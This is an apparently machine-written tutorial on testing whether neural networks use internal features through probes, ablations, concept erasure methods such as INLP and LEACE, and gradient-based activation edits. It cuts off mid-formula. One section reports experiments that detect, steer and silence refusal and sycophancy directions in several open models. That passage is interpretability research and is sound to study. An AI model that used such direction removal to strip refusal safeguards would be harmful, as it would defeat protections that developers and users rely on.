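# Testing whether a neural network uses an internal feature: perturbation and intervention methods

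## What it means for a network to use a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of intermediate computations. Researchers can record every number in those computations, and they often find that the numbers encode a recognisable property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, whether a film review is favourable, or where the pieces stand on a game board. Recording alone cannot show whether the network uses that property, so researchers change the numbers in the middle of a run and see whether and how the output changes.

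### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and produces a new list for the next layer. The list at a given layer and position, for a given input, is an *activation*, written h. In a language model, each position corresponds to a token, which is a word or part of a word. There, h often has thousands of entries.

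Most current language models are transformers, whose layers add to the list they receive instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the update at layer ℓ comes to this, if one abbreviates the two additions as a and m:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here a_ℓ is the output of the attention part of the layer, which moves information between positions, and m_ℓ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. Whatever layer 3 adds to the stream is still there at layer 30 unless something in between cancels it, even if no layer uses it.

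An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and a *direction* is a vector v in that space. The product v·h gives the position of h along v. If v·h is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones, v is a candidate for the direction that carries grammatical number. A *feature* is then the property together with the direction or subspace that supposedly carries it. (Barez and colleagues build causal relevance into their definition of a feature. The looser sense is handier for testing, because it doesn't assume the answer.)

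To find such directions, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from h. A linear probe learns W and b from labelled examples, computes Wh + b, and picks the label with the highest score. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe does well on activations it was not trained on, the property is *decodable*.

### Why decodable does not mean used

Consider a network with two internal units. The property z is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the first layer writes it twice:

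h₁ = z, h₂ = z, output = 2·h₁

The network produces a plural verb when its output is positive and a singular verb when its output is negative. A probe on h₂ correctly distinguishes singular from plural every time, but flipping h₂ from z to −z leaves the output at 2z. Flipping h₁ instead makes the verb wrong on every sentence.

Training the probe on both units doesn't show which one the network uses. The probe's prediction is the sign of a·h₁ + b·h₂, which is correct whenever a + b is positive. For example, a = −1 and b = 2 give a perfect probe, even though the weight on h₁, the only unit the network uses, has the wrong sign.

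Trained networks acquire units like h₂ without anyone intending it. Researchers took a few years to take this seriously, and their first doubts were about the probes themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe has learned and be weak evidence about the network. To check for this, they used a *control task*, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 tags as a real part-of-speech task, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

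On activations from ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but much better at memorizing the random ones. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Research on interventions uses the same word for how little an edit disturbs the properties it does not target. The gap also complicated comparisons between layers, because ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points on the real tags, but the second layer's gap was 5.4 points wider.

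Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Such a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position in the chain, so the paper also trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

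But a control task does not guard against h₂. A probe on h₂ receives only two values, so it cannot memorise random tags for thousands of words and would easily pass the check.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tests whether a probe can detect a property that was useless for the network's training task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers built training sets in which one property never varied. In one set, all 69,652 pairs were in the past tense, so telling past from present could not help with the task. They trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense, where guessing gives 50%. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe scored 82.8% after training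 on the past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on the ordinary ones. The same comparison for the subject's number (singular or plural) gave 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the same architecture started from random vectors and trained on the full data, accuracy at predicting tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and accuracy still barely depended on whether tense could help with the task. In another experiment, networks learned to compare the first letters of artificial strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. Probes detected the c with accuracy far above chance, though less accurately when the network was small.

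The experiment shows that the probe's score was about the same whether or not the networks used tense, so the score cannot be evidence of use. It does not show that the networks trained on ordinary data ignored tense. Ravichander and colleagues suggested intervening on the activations as one possible next step.

### Three conditions for use

A network *uses* a feature on a set of inputs if the feature's natural variation across those inputs changes what later layers compute and, as a result, the output. This requires the activation to track the property the feature represents, later layers to respond to that activation, and the output to depend on their response.

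Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The unit h₂ tracks number perfectly, but nothing later in the network depends on it. If we add two later units, h₃ = h₂ and h₄ = −h₂, and let the output be 2·h₁ + h₃ + h₄, then flipping h₂ changes both later units, but the changes cancel in the output. If we instead add a unit h₅ that is 0 on every real input, and let the output be 2·h₁ + 10·h₅, then setting h₅ to 1 raises the output by 10. The network still does not use h₅ for anything, because h₅ never changes on real inputs.

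The words "on a set of inputs" also matter, because a network may use a feature on some inputs but not others. English verbs agree with their subjects in the present tense ("the keys are", "the key is") but mostly don't in the past ("the keys fell", "the key fell"), so a network could use the subject's number before present-tense verbs but not before past-tense ones.

### Interventions and their effects

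An *intervention* runs the network on an input x, replaces the activation h at some point with a chosen value h′, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. With M for some score of the output, the effect is

effect = M(output with h) − M(output with h′)

The methods differ mainly in how they choose h′. It can be h with a direction removed, h plus some vector, or an activation from a run on another sentence.

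The choice of M is less innocent than it looks. A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. For agreement one would take LD = logit(are) − logit(is) on plural subjects, the reverse on singular ones, and report

change in logit difference = LD(h) − LD(h′)

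*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures interventions this way on a task where a model has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. The average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1 for the right name. The paper reports the change caused by an intervention as a fraction of the original difference, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the two names become equally likely.

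The change in accuracy is simpler:

change in accuracy = accuracy(h) − accuracy(h′)

Accuracy is less sensitive than logit difference. An edit that cuts the logit difference between the right and wrong names from 3.5 to 0.5 lowers the odds from 33 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, but accuracy doesn't change because the right name still has the higher logit.

Both measures need the researcher to name the competing answers beforehand. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does not. It compares the whole output distribution before the edit, P, with the distribution afterwards, Q:

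KL = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over all tokens y

This measure detects effects nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show how the output changed. A clean switch from "are" to "is" can produce the same number as a collapse into nonsense.

The choice of measure can change which part of a network appears to do the important computation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared logit difference with plain probability when looking for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The paper's ratio for how far the last token of the subject stands out was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. With a second way of corrupting the input, the ratios were 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends trying many measures and trusting logit difference most where they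 conflict. That seems sensible for grammatical agreement, where two verb forms compete, but it is less useful where the output is a paragraph.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour suffers without it, and *sufficient* if the behaviour survives on that component alone. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores, averaged over inputs:

necessity = 1 − M(component replaced) / M(network untouched)

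sufficiency = M(everything else replaced) / M(network untouched)

In the two-unit network, we define M as z times the output, so M is positive when the verb is right. We replace units with 0, their average when singular and plural are equally common. Unit h₁ then scores 1 on both necessity and sufficiency, and h₂ scores 0 on both.

This fails if we change the network slightly so that its output is h₁ + h₂. Removing either unit halves the output, so each has a necessity of 0.5. But the output keeps the correct sign, so a researcher who measures necessity by counting correct verbs would get 0 for each unit and might conclude that the network uses neither. Ravichander and colleagues proposed that if a network keeps its accuracy when a property is suppressed, it does not need that property for the task. That inference works only if the suppression reaches every copy of the property. Barez and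 colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not show that information is unused, because redundant copies or other pathways may preserve the behaviour.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a component encodes a property because the output depends on it. If the output is 2·h₁·g, where g is 1 whenever a verb is due, then setting g to 0 destroys the answer, so g is necessary. But g is the same for singular and plural subjects, so it carries no information about number. A big drop after an ablation shows that the component matters for the behaviour, but connecting the component with the property requires the probe or something like it.

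A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that circuits in real networks are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### Pearl's three rungs

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the first two with medicine. What we can infer about a disease from a symptom is a question of association, and whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache is a question of intervention. A counterfactual question is whether my headache would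 have gone away without the aspirin, given that I took it and the headache went away.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability and argue that many papers describe evidence from one rung as if it came from a higher one. Their running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. In the table, y is the output and do(h := h′) means setting the activation to h′, rather than observing that it has that value.

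| Rung | Expression | What the evidence licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y given h) | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | P(y given do(h := h′)) | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | P(y under h′, given that h and y occurred) | On this run, the edit would have caused refusal | The same edit works on other inputs |

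In the two-unit network, the bottom two rungs give different probabilities. Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common. Among inputs where h₂ happens to be 1, the output is 2 with probability 1. If someone sets h₂ to 1 on every input, the output is 2 with probability ½, the same as without the intervention.

*A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition: X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to one value instead of another can change the distribution of Y. By that definition, h₁ has an effect and h₂ does not. h₅ also has an effect, even though it is 0 on all real inputs. Use is therefore narrower than causal effect, because it counts only the variation that real inputs produce.

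Anyone with a network's weights can test a counterfactual about a raw activation by running the same prompt again with h′ in place of h and observing the result. For such edits, Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in holding that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Counterfactuals about the property itself are harder to verify, such as what activation the network would have computed for the same sentence if its subject had been plural and everything else the same. In the toy network the answer is (−z, −z), but for a vector with thousands of entries nobody knows the answer, and the available evidence usually fits several. This is the problem of identifiability.

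### Harding's criteria for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for testing whether a component of a language model *represents* a property: information, use and misrepresentation.

Activations h carry information about a property Z if knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z, and a probe can establish that they do. The amount of information is H(Z) − H(Z given h), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z given h). For example, if Z is singular or plural and the two are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, so if a probe has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, h carries at least 0.8 bits of information about Z.

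Harding proposes that a network uses information about a property on a given input if the output gets worse when someone reduces that information and leaves the activation h otherwise unchanged. Both conditions are hard to make precise because nobody knows how the later layers decode h, so she uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An edit counts as reducing the information only if it makes every successful probe of a plausible kind less certain. A plausible probe is one suited to the later layers, such as a linear probe if those layers are linear, though she grants that deciding which probes qualify is an open problem. The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence close to 0. Later work calls the requirement on the targeted property *completeness* and the requirement on all the others *selectivity*.

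Her example shows why the second demand is needed. When BERT, an early transformer, fills the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us", it correctly rates "waves" above "wave". Suppose a researcher erases information about grammatical number from the activation, and BERT then rates the two forms about equally. This doesn't prove that BERT uses that information, because the same edit may have scrambled its information about which words belong together, and that could be why the preference disappeared.

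Harding's "information" condition matches the condition that the activation tracks the property, and her "use" condition combines reading and dependence. But she requires the output to get *worse*, whereas the definition of use above requires only that it change. Suppose a network relies on the number of the nearest noun, "children", and so wrongly writes "wave". Erasing that feature would improve the answer, but it would be odd to say that the network was not using it.

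Misrepresentation requires that the activation could, at least in principle, represent the input incorrectly. Researchers can test for this by moving the activation towards the true value, leaving other properties unchanged, and checking whether the output improves. For example, if the toy network's first layer incorrectly outputs h₁ = −1 for a plural subject, setting h₁ to +1 corrects the verb.

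*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out similar conditions for beliefs, finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a diagnostic list can leave misrepresentation out. It also objects that Harding makes her criteria less general by tying them to a particular task. This is hardly a defect in a claim about use, since a network always uses a feature on some set of inputs. Repairing a misrepresentation is a good experiment whether or not misrepresentation is kept as a criterion, because almost any crude change to an activation can damage an output, but few arbitrary edits will correct a mistake.

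Harding took the term "ablate" from *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022), which reports a similar test on five image networks. Lovering and Pavlick showed the networks artificial pictures from 18 classes, each a combination of three simple concepts such as "horizontal", "oval" and "fuzzy". Removing a concept should have reduced accuracy to chance on the classes that contain it and not changed it on the others. The networks failed this causal test, though they passed tests of whether concepts follow the image, recur across examples and can be separated from one another. But Lovering and Pavlick removed only one linear direction per concept, and they expected that newer removal methods would probably give different results. The networks may not have used the concepts, or enough of each concept may have survived the removal for the networks to keep using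 it.

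## Removing a feature: ablation and concept erasure

An obvious way to test whether a network uses a feature is to remove the feature and see whether the output gets worse. It is hard to remove all of the feature and nothing else, and hard to interpret the result if the output barely changes.

### Projecting out a direction

Suppose a unit vector v (a vector of length 1) carries the feature. Subtracting the component of h along v gives

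h′ = h − (v·h)v

Since v·v = 1, v·h′ is 0 for every input, and the part of h perpendicular to v doesn't change. Subtracting the component along each of several mutually perpendicular directions removes them all.

The result depends on the choice of v. In the two-unit network, h is (z, z) and the output is 2·h₁. Projecting out (1, 0) gives h′ = (0, z), so the output is 0 and the verb form is left to chance. But the perfect probe with weights −1 and 2 points along v = (−1, 2)/√5. Projecting out that direction gives h′ = (1.2z, 0.6z). The output rises from 2z to 2.4z, and a new probe can still read z from either unit. A researcher who relied on the original probe would wrongly conclude that the network does not use number.

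The projection is a *zero ablation*, because it sets the coordinate v·h to 0. *Mean ablation* sets the coordinate to its average m over many inputs:

h′ = h − (v·h − m)v

*Resample ablation* replaces m in this formula with the coordinate's value on another, randomly chosen input. Researchers also apply all three kinds of ablation to the whole output of a component, such as an attention head, one of several units that run in parallel in an attention layer.

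These ablations can give different results. In the network with output 2·h₁·g, zero ablation of g makes the output 0, but mean and resample ablation change nothing, since g is 1 whenever a verb is due. The online notes *Causal Interventions* explain more generally that each replacement defines a different counterfactual, so a head can look important under one and irrelevant under another.

Resampling fits the definition of use best because it inserts only values that real inputs produce, although the new value may still clash with the rest of h. It is also noisy, because a random sentence has a subject of the same number about half the time, and then the swap changes nothing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect of resampling varied substantially from one to the next.

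### INLP, RLACE and LEACE

Concept erasure methods use labelled examples to determine what to remove. The three best-known methods take a set of labelled activations and return a transformation that should prevent linear probes from predicting the labels better than chance.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear classifier with weight matrix W to predict the property, then projects the activations onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors x with Wx = 0. This makes that classifier useless, but another might still succeed, so INLP trains a new one on the projected activations, removes its directions too, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the most common label. INLP guarantees only that the classifiers it has found no longer work, and researchers check whether others exist by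 training more.

In the two-unit example, INLP might first remove (−1, 2)/√5 and then need a second round to remove the remaining direction, which would leave nothing of h. Real activations have more dimensions, but they also lose some in each round, up to as many as the property has labels.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead look for the smallest damaging projection directly. Their method, RLACE, also takes in the number k of dimensions to remove, and sets up a game between a projection P and a linear predictor θ:

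min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ)

The predictor is trained to recover the label yᵢ from the projected activation Pxᵢ, while the projection P is chosen to maximize the predictor's error. For linear regression, this problem has an exact solution. For classification, RLACE enlarges the set of allowed projections to a convex set, which is easier to search, and alternates small updates to the predictor and the projection, so its success should again be checked with newly trained probes.

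On short biographies encoded by BERT, a probe predicted the person's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing a single direction with RLACE lowered this to 52.5%, about the score for always guessing the more common gender. Removing one direction with INLP lowered it only to 99.0%, and it took about 100 INLP directions to erase gender. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession was 79.1% before any removal, 78.9% after RLACE, and 71.9% after removing the 100 or so INLP directions.

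An even simpler method, *mean projection*, removes the direction between the classes' average activations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that if every class has the same mean activation, and only then, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for all convex losses, including the usual ones for training probes.

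One half of the proof shows that if all the classes share a mean, no linear probe can beat a constant prediction. A linear probe's average prediction on a class is its prediction at the class mean, so if the means are equal, its average prediction is the same for every class. With a convex loss, the probe's average loss on each class is at least the loss of that average prediction. The probe therefore does no better than always predicting that average.

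Many transformations equalise the means. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all those of the form Ah + b:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation, and W now stands for a matrix that rescales the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula requires no training because it uses only averages and covariances. If the activations have mean zero and uncorrelated entries of variance 1, it reduces to h − (v·h)v, with v along the difference between two class means. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the corresponding result for steering vectors used to erase a concept.

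LEACE's guarantee is the strongest of the three, but it covers only linear probes trained with convex losses, on data distributed like the examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their means are equal. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and the other has 0, 0 and 0. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but the rule "below −0.5 is the first class" classifies five of the six values correctly.

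### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased a property from BERT's last-layer activations, passed the result to the part of the model that predicts the word, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. If this reduced accuracy by as much, they saw no evidence that BERT used the property.

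The table gives their results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Without any intervention its accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role (such as subject) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
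| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could tell where phrases start and end far more accurately than the roughly 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing this information slightly improved word prediction. Syntactic role was the hardest property to decode, and erasing it did the most damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after erasure was only about 0.09 (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because with six points a correlation would have to be near 0.9 to reach significance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because they were clearly decodable and erasing them did no harm at that layer.

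Erasing phrase boundaries may have done harm in earlier layers. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, this erasure hurt most in layers 5 to 7. Erasing coarse part of speech affected some kinds of words much more than others. Accuracy on conjunctions dropped from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

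The size of the effects is hard to interpret because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. INLP needed 765 directions to erase fine part of speech, and accuracy fell to 14.6% after erasure but to 4.9% after random removal. Random removal also did more damage than erasure for syntactic role. The method counts a property as used only if erasing it does more damage than random removal, so these results gave no evidence that BERT uses either property.

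BERT's word-prediction accuracy was higher with gentler erasure methods. LEACE left it at 86.8% after removing syntactic role, 71.0% after removing fine part of speech and 90.2% after removing coarse part of speech, compared with about 94% after matched random removals. So BERT does seem to depend on something these edits remove, but most of the original 87-point drop for syntactic role came from damage to other information.

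The choice of method also changed which layer appeared to matter most. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test one layer at a time, the effect was largest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17.

### Erasure can remove correlated properties

Random removal controls for general damage, but not for damage to a particular property correlated with the target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use such a property even when the target feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose coordinate p carries the target, coordinate m carries something else, and both are always +1 or both −1. A probe that reads p alone is perfect, and each point lies at distance 1 from its decision boundary. A probe that reads p + m is also perfect, but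 the distance is √2. Training that maximizes the margin therefore selects the second probe, and projecting out its direction sets both coordinates to zero. The proof only requires p and m to agree on the examples closest to the boundary.

To see whether this matters in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples where a given concept never varied, so that the classifiers would not use it. They then removed the concept with INLP, which should not have affected accuracy. In one task, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. Its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance. In another, the classifier had to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Its accuracy also fell to chance, unless the concept and the answer were uncorrelated in the data used for erasure.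 A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the erased concepts.

Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. At one level of correlation, by the time the number-word classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. This happened because the projection had mixed length into the coordinates the classifier used.

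LEACE makes smaller edits but can still make a network appear to use a feature it doesn't use. Suppose two features, p and m, are each +1 half the time and −1 otherwise, and they agree in 80% of examples. Erasing p with LEACE sets p to 0 and changes m to m − 0.6p. A network that outputs m doesn't use p, but its average score for the right answer still falls from 1 to 0.64. This false alarm would appear in logit differences but not in accuracy, which stays perfect.

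In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back as an explicit label, retrained the layer that followed, and checked whether accuracy recovered. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for syntactic role, so erasing syntactic role had also removed something else. Full recovery is less informative because, as they acknowledge, the retrained layer may use the label to make up for other losses.

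A better remedy is to break the correlation in the examples used for erasure, for instance by using equal numbers of sentences for each combination of p and m. This works only for correlated properties that someone has identified and labelled. SPLINCE, a later method described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, preserves the covariance between the activations and the main task's label. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) doubt that anyone can ensure an edit to the activation changes only one property. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, they instead change the gender or number of a noun in the sentence itself. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured completeness and selectivity directly in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They reply that the most serious problems generally affect removal but not counterfactual edits.

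### Information can survive in nonlinear form

After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%. After RLACE, nonlinear classifiers scored above 90% on the same kind of task. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended RLACE's minimax game to nonlinear predictors. The method could hide the information from any one type of predictor it was trained against, but other types still recovered it.

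For example, suppose two units are each +1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether they agree. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing, but a later layer can recover the property perfectly by multiplying the two units.

Nonlinear layers after the edit may recover a feature that linear probes cannot. This is not a concern if only a linear layer follows, as Elazar and colleagues treat their main experiment, because that layer has the same limits as the probes. When they erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers may have decoded nonlinear remnants, or attention may have brought the information back from neighbouring words.

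*LEACE* tries to block these routes with *concept scrubbing*, which erases the property at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations already altered by the earlier erasers. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone. A model missing only part-of-speech information should not do that badly, so some of the increase probably comes from damage to other information.

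### Later components can compensate

Ablation can also miss a feature that the network does use. Let the output be h₁ + b, where b is a backup unit that equals h₂ when h₁ is 0 and equals 0 otherwise. On real inputs, h₁ produces the whole output. Setting h₁ to 0 switches on b, and the output stays the same. But flipping h₁ from z to −z makes every verb wrong.

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's *direct effect*, meaning what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token without passing through later layers. They then ablated the layer and measured the total change in that logit. For most prompts and layers, the total change was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt later layers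 that depend on the missing output.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than usual. They named this compensation, which was usually partial, the *Hydra effect*. Later feed-forward layers also compensated. They normally lower the top-ranked token's logit, and they lowered it less when the attention layer contributed less.

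Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation after ablating single attention heads, on ordinary text from the models' training data. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

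Some self-repair happens without any backup component. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller factor, which increases the effect of the other components' outputs. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. The rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it mattered most, the factor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

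So a small effect does not show that the network ignores a feature. *Causal Interventions* treats the effect of ablating one component as a lower bound on its causal role, which is reasonable as long as the ablation does not disrupt anything else. Researchers can also ablate a suspected backup together with the target, but this works only for backups they have identified. In the example above, removing h₁ and b together brings the output to 0.

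Researchers can also freeze later components at the values they had in the untouched run, so that the ablation cannot change them. Rushing and Nanda used freezing to isolate the effect of the rescaling, by comparing runs in which they froze everything after the head with runs in which they froze everything except the scaling factor. But freezing also stops later layers from using a feature as they normally would, so a head that only passes information to other heads would appear to do nothing.

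### Detecting, steering and silencing

Researchers can use a direction found by a probe to detect a behaviour, to steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction, or to suppress the behaviour by projecting the direction out. In 2026 an independent researcher tested whether one direction can do all three for two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four model families. For each behaviour, the researcher found one direction from the difference between class means and another by logistic regression.

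Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour well, with a chance of at least 91% of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. Steering worked in every case, with larger pushes producing larger changes. Silencing was much less dependable:

| Model and behaviour | Mean difference silences? | Logistic regression silences? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, refusals rose by 3 points | Yes |
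| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Mistral, refusal | No, and detection was at chance | No at three of four checkpoints |

The researcher blames confounds such as sentence length or formality. If these differ between the classes, the mean difference may point mostly along the confound, and projecting it out may leave the direction that controls refusal largely intact. On Gemma-2, it did help to remove the strongest direction of variation within the classes before computing the means, and silencing the resulting direction then cut refusals by 17 points.

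But confounds cannot be the whole explanation. Projecting out the difference in means gives both classes the same mean, so by LEACE's theorem no linear probe trained on those examples could still distinguish them. If Gemma-2 kept refusing, it probably relied on nonlinear information, other layers or self-repair, which the researcher also mentions as a possibility.

The researcher then proposed a rule for choosing between the plain and the corrected mean difference. The rule selects the plain version if the cosine between them is at least 0.80, and the corrected version otherwise. It flags the case if projecting out the chosen direction does not reliably reduce the behaviour. In 22 test cases, the rule found a direction whose removal reliably reduced the behaviour in all 17 where one existed, and flagged the other 5. But the researcher set the threshold using the same data, so the perfect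 score does not show that the rule would work for other behaviours.

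## Changing a feature by a gradient-based attack

Researchers can change a feature's value, for example from plural to singular, instead of removing the feature. This *counterfactual edit* allows a more specific prediction than erasure, because the output should change to suit the new value, not merely get worse. The hard part is finding an activation that carries the new value. One method comes from attacks on image classifiers, which use the classifier's gradient to compute a tiny change to a picture that can produce almost any label the attacker chooses. The same calculation works on activations, with a probe in place of the image classifier.

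### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) describe the general procedure. They train a probe to predict a property from one layer's activations, then take an input with activation h for which the property has the value z. They pick another value z′ and compute the probe's loss L(h, z′), which is high when the probe's prediction is far from z′. Each entry of the gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding entry of h rose, so moving h slightly against the gradient brings the prediction closer to z′. The probe's weights stay fixed, and h may move at most a distance ε. The resulting activation, h′, replaces h in the network, and the later layers compute the output from it.

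The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step:

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L(h, z′))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry's gradient, so every entry with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

h_(t+1) = Π[h_t − α · sign(∇L(h_t, z′))]

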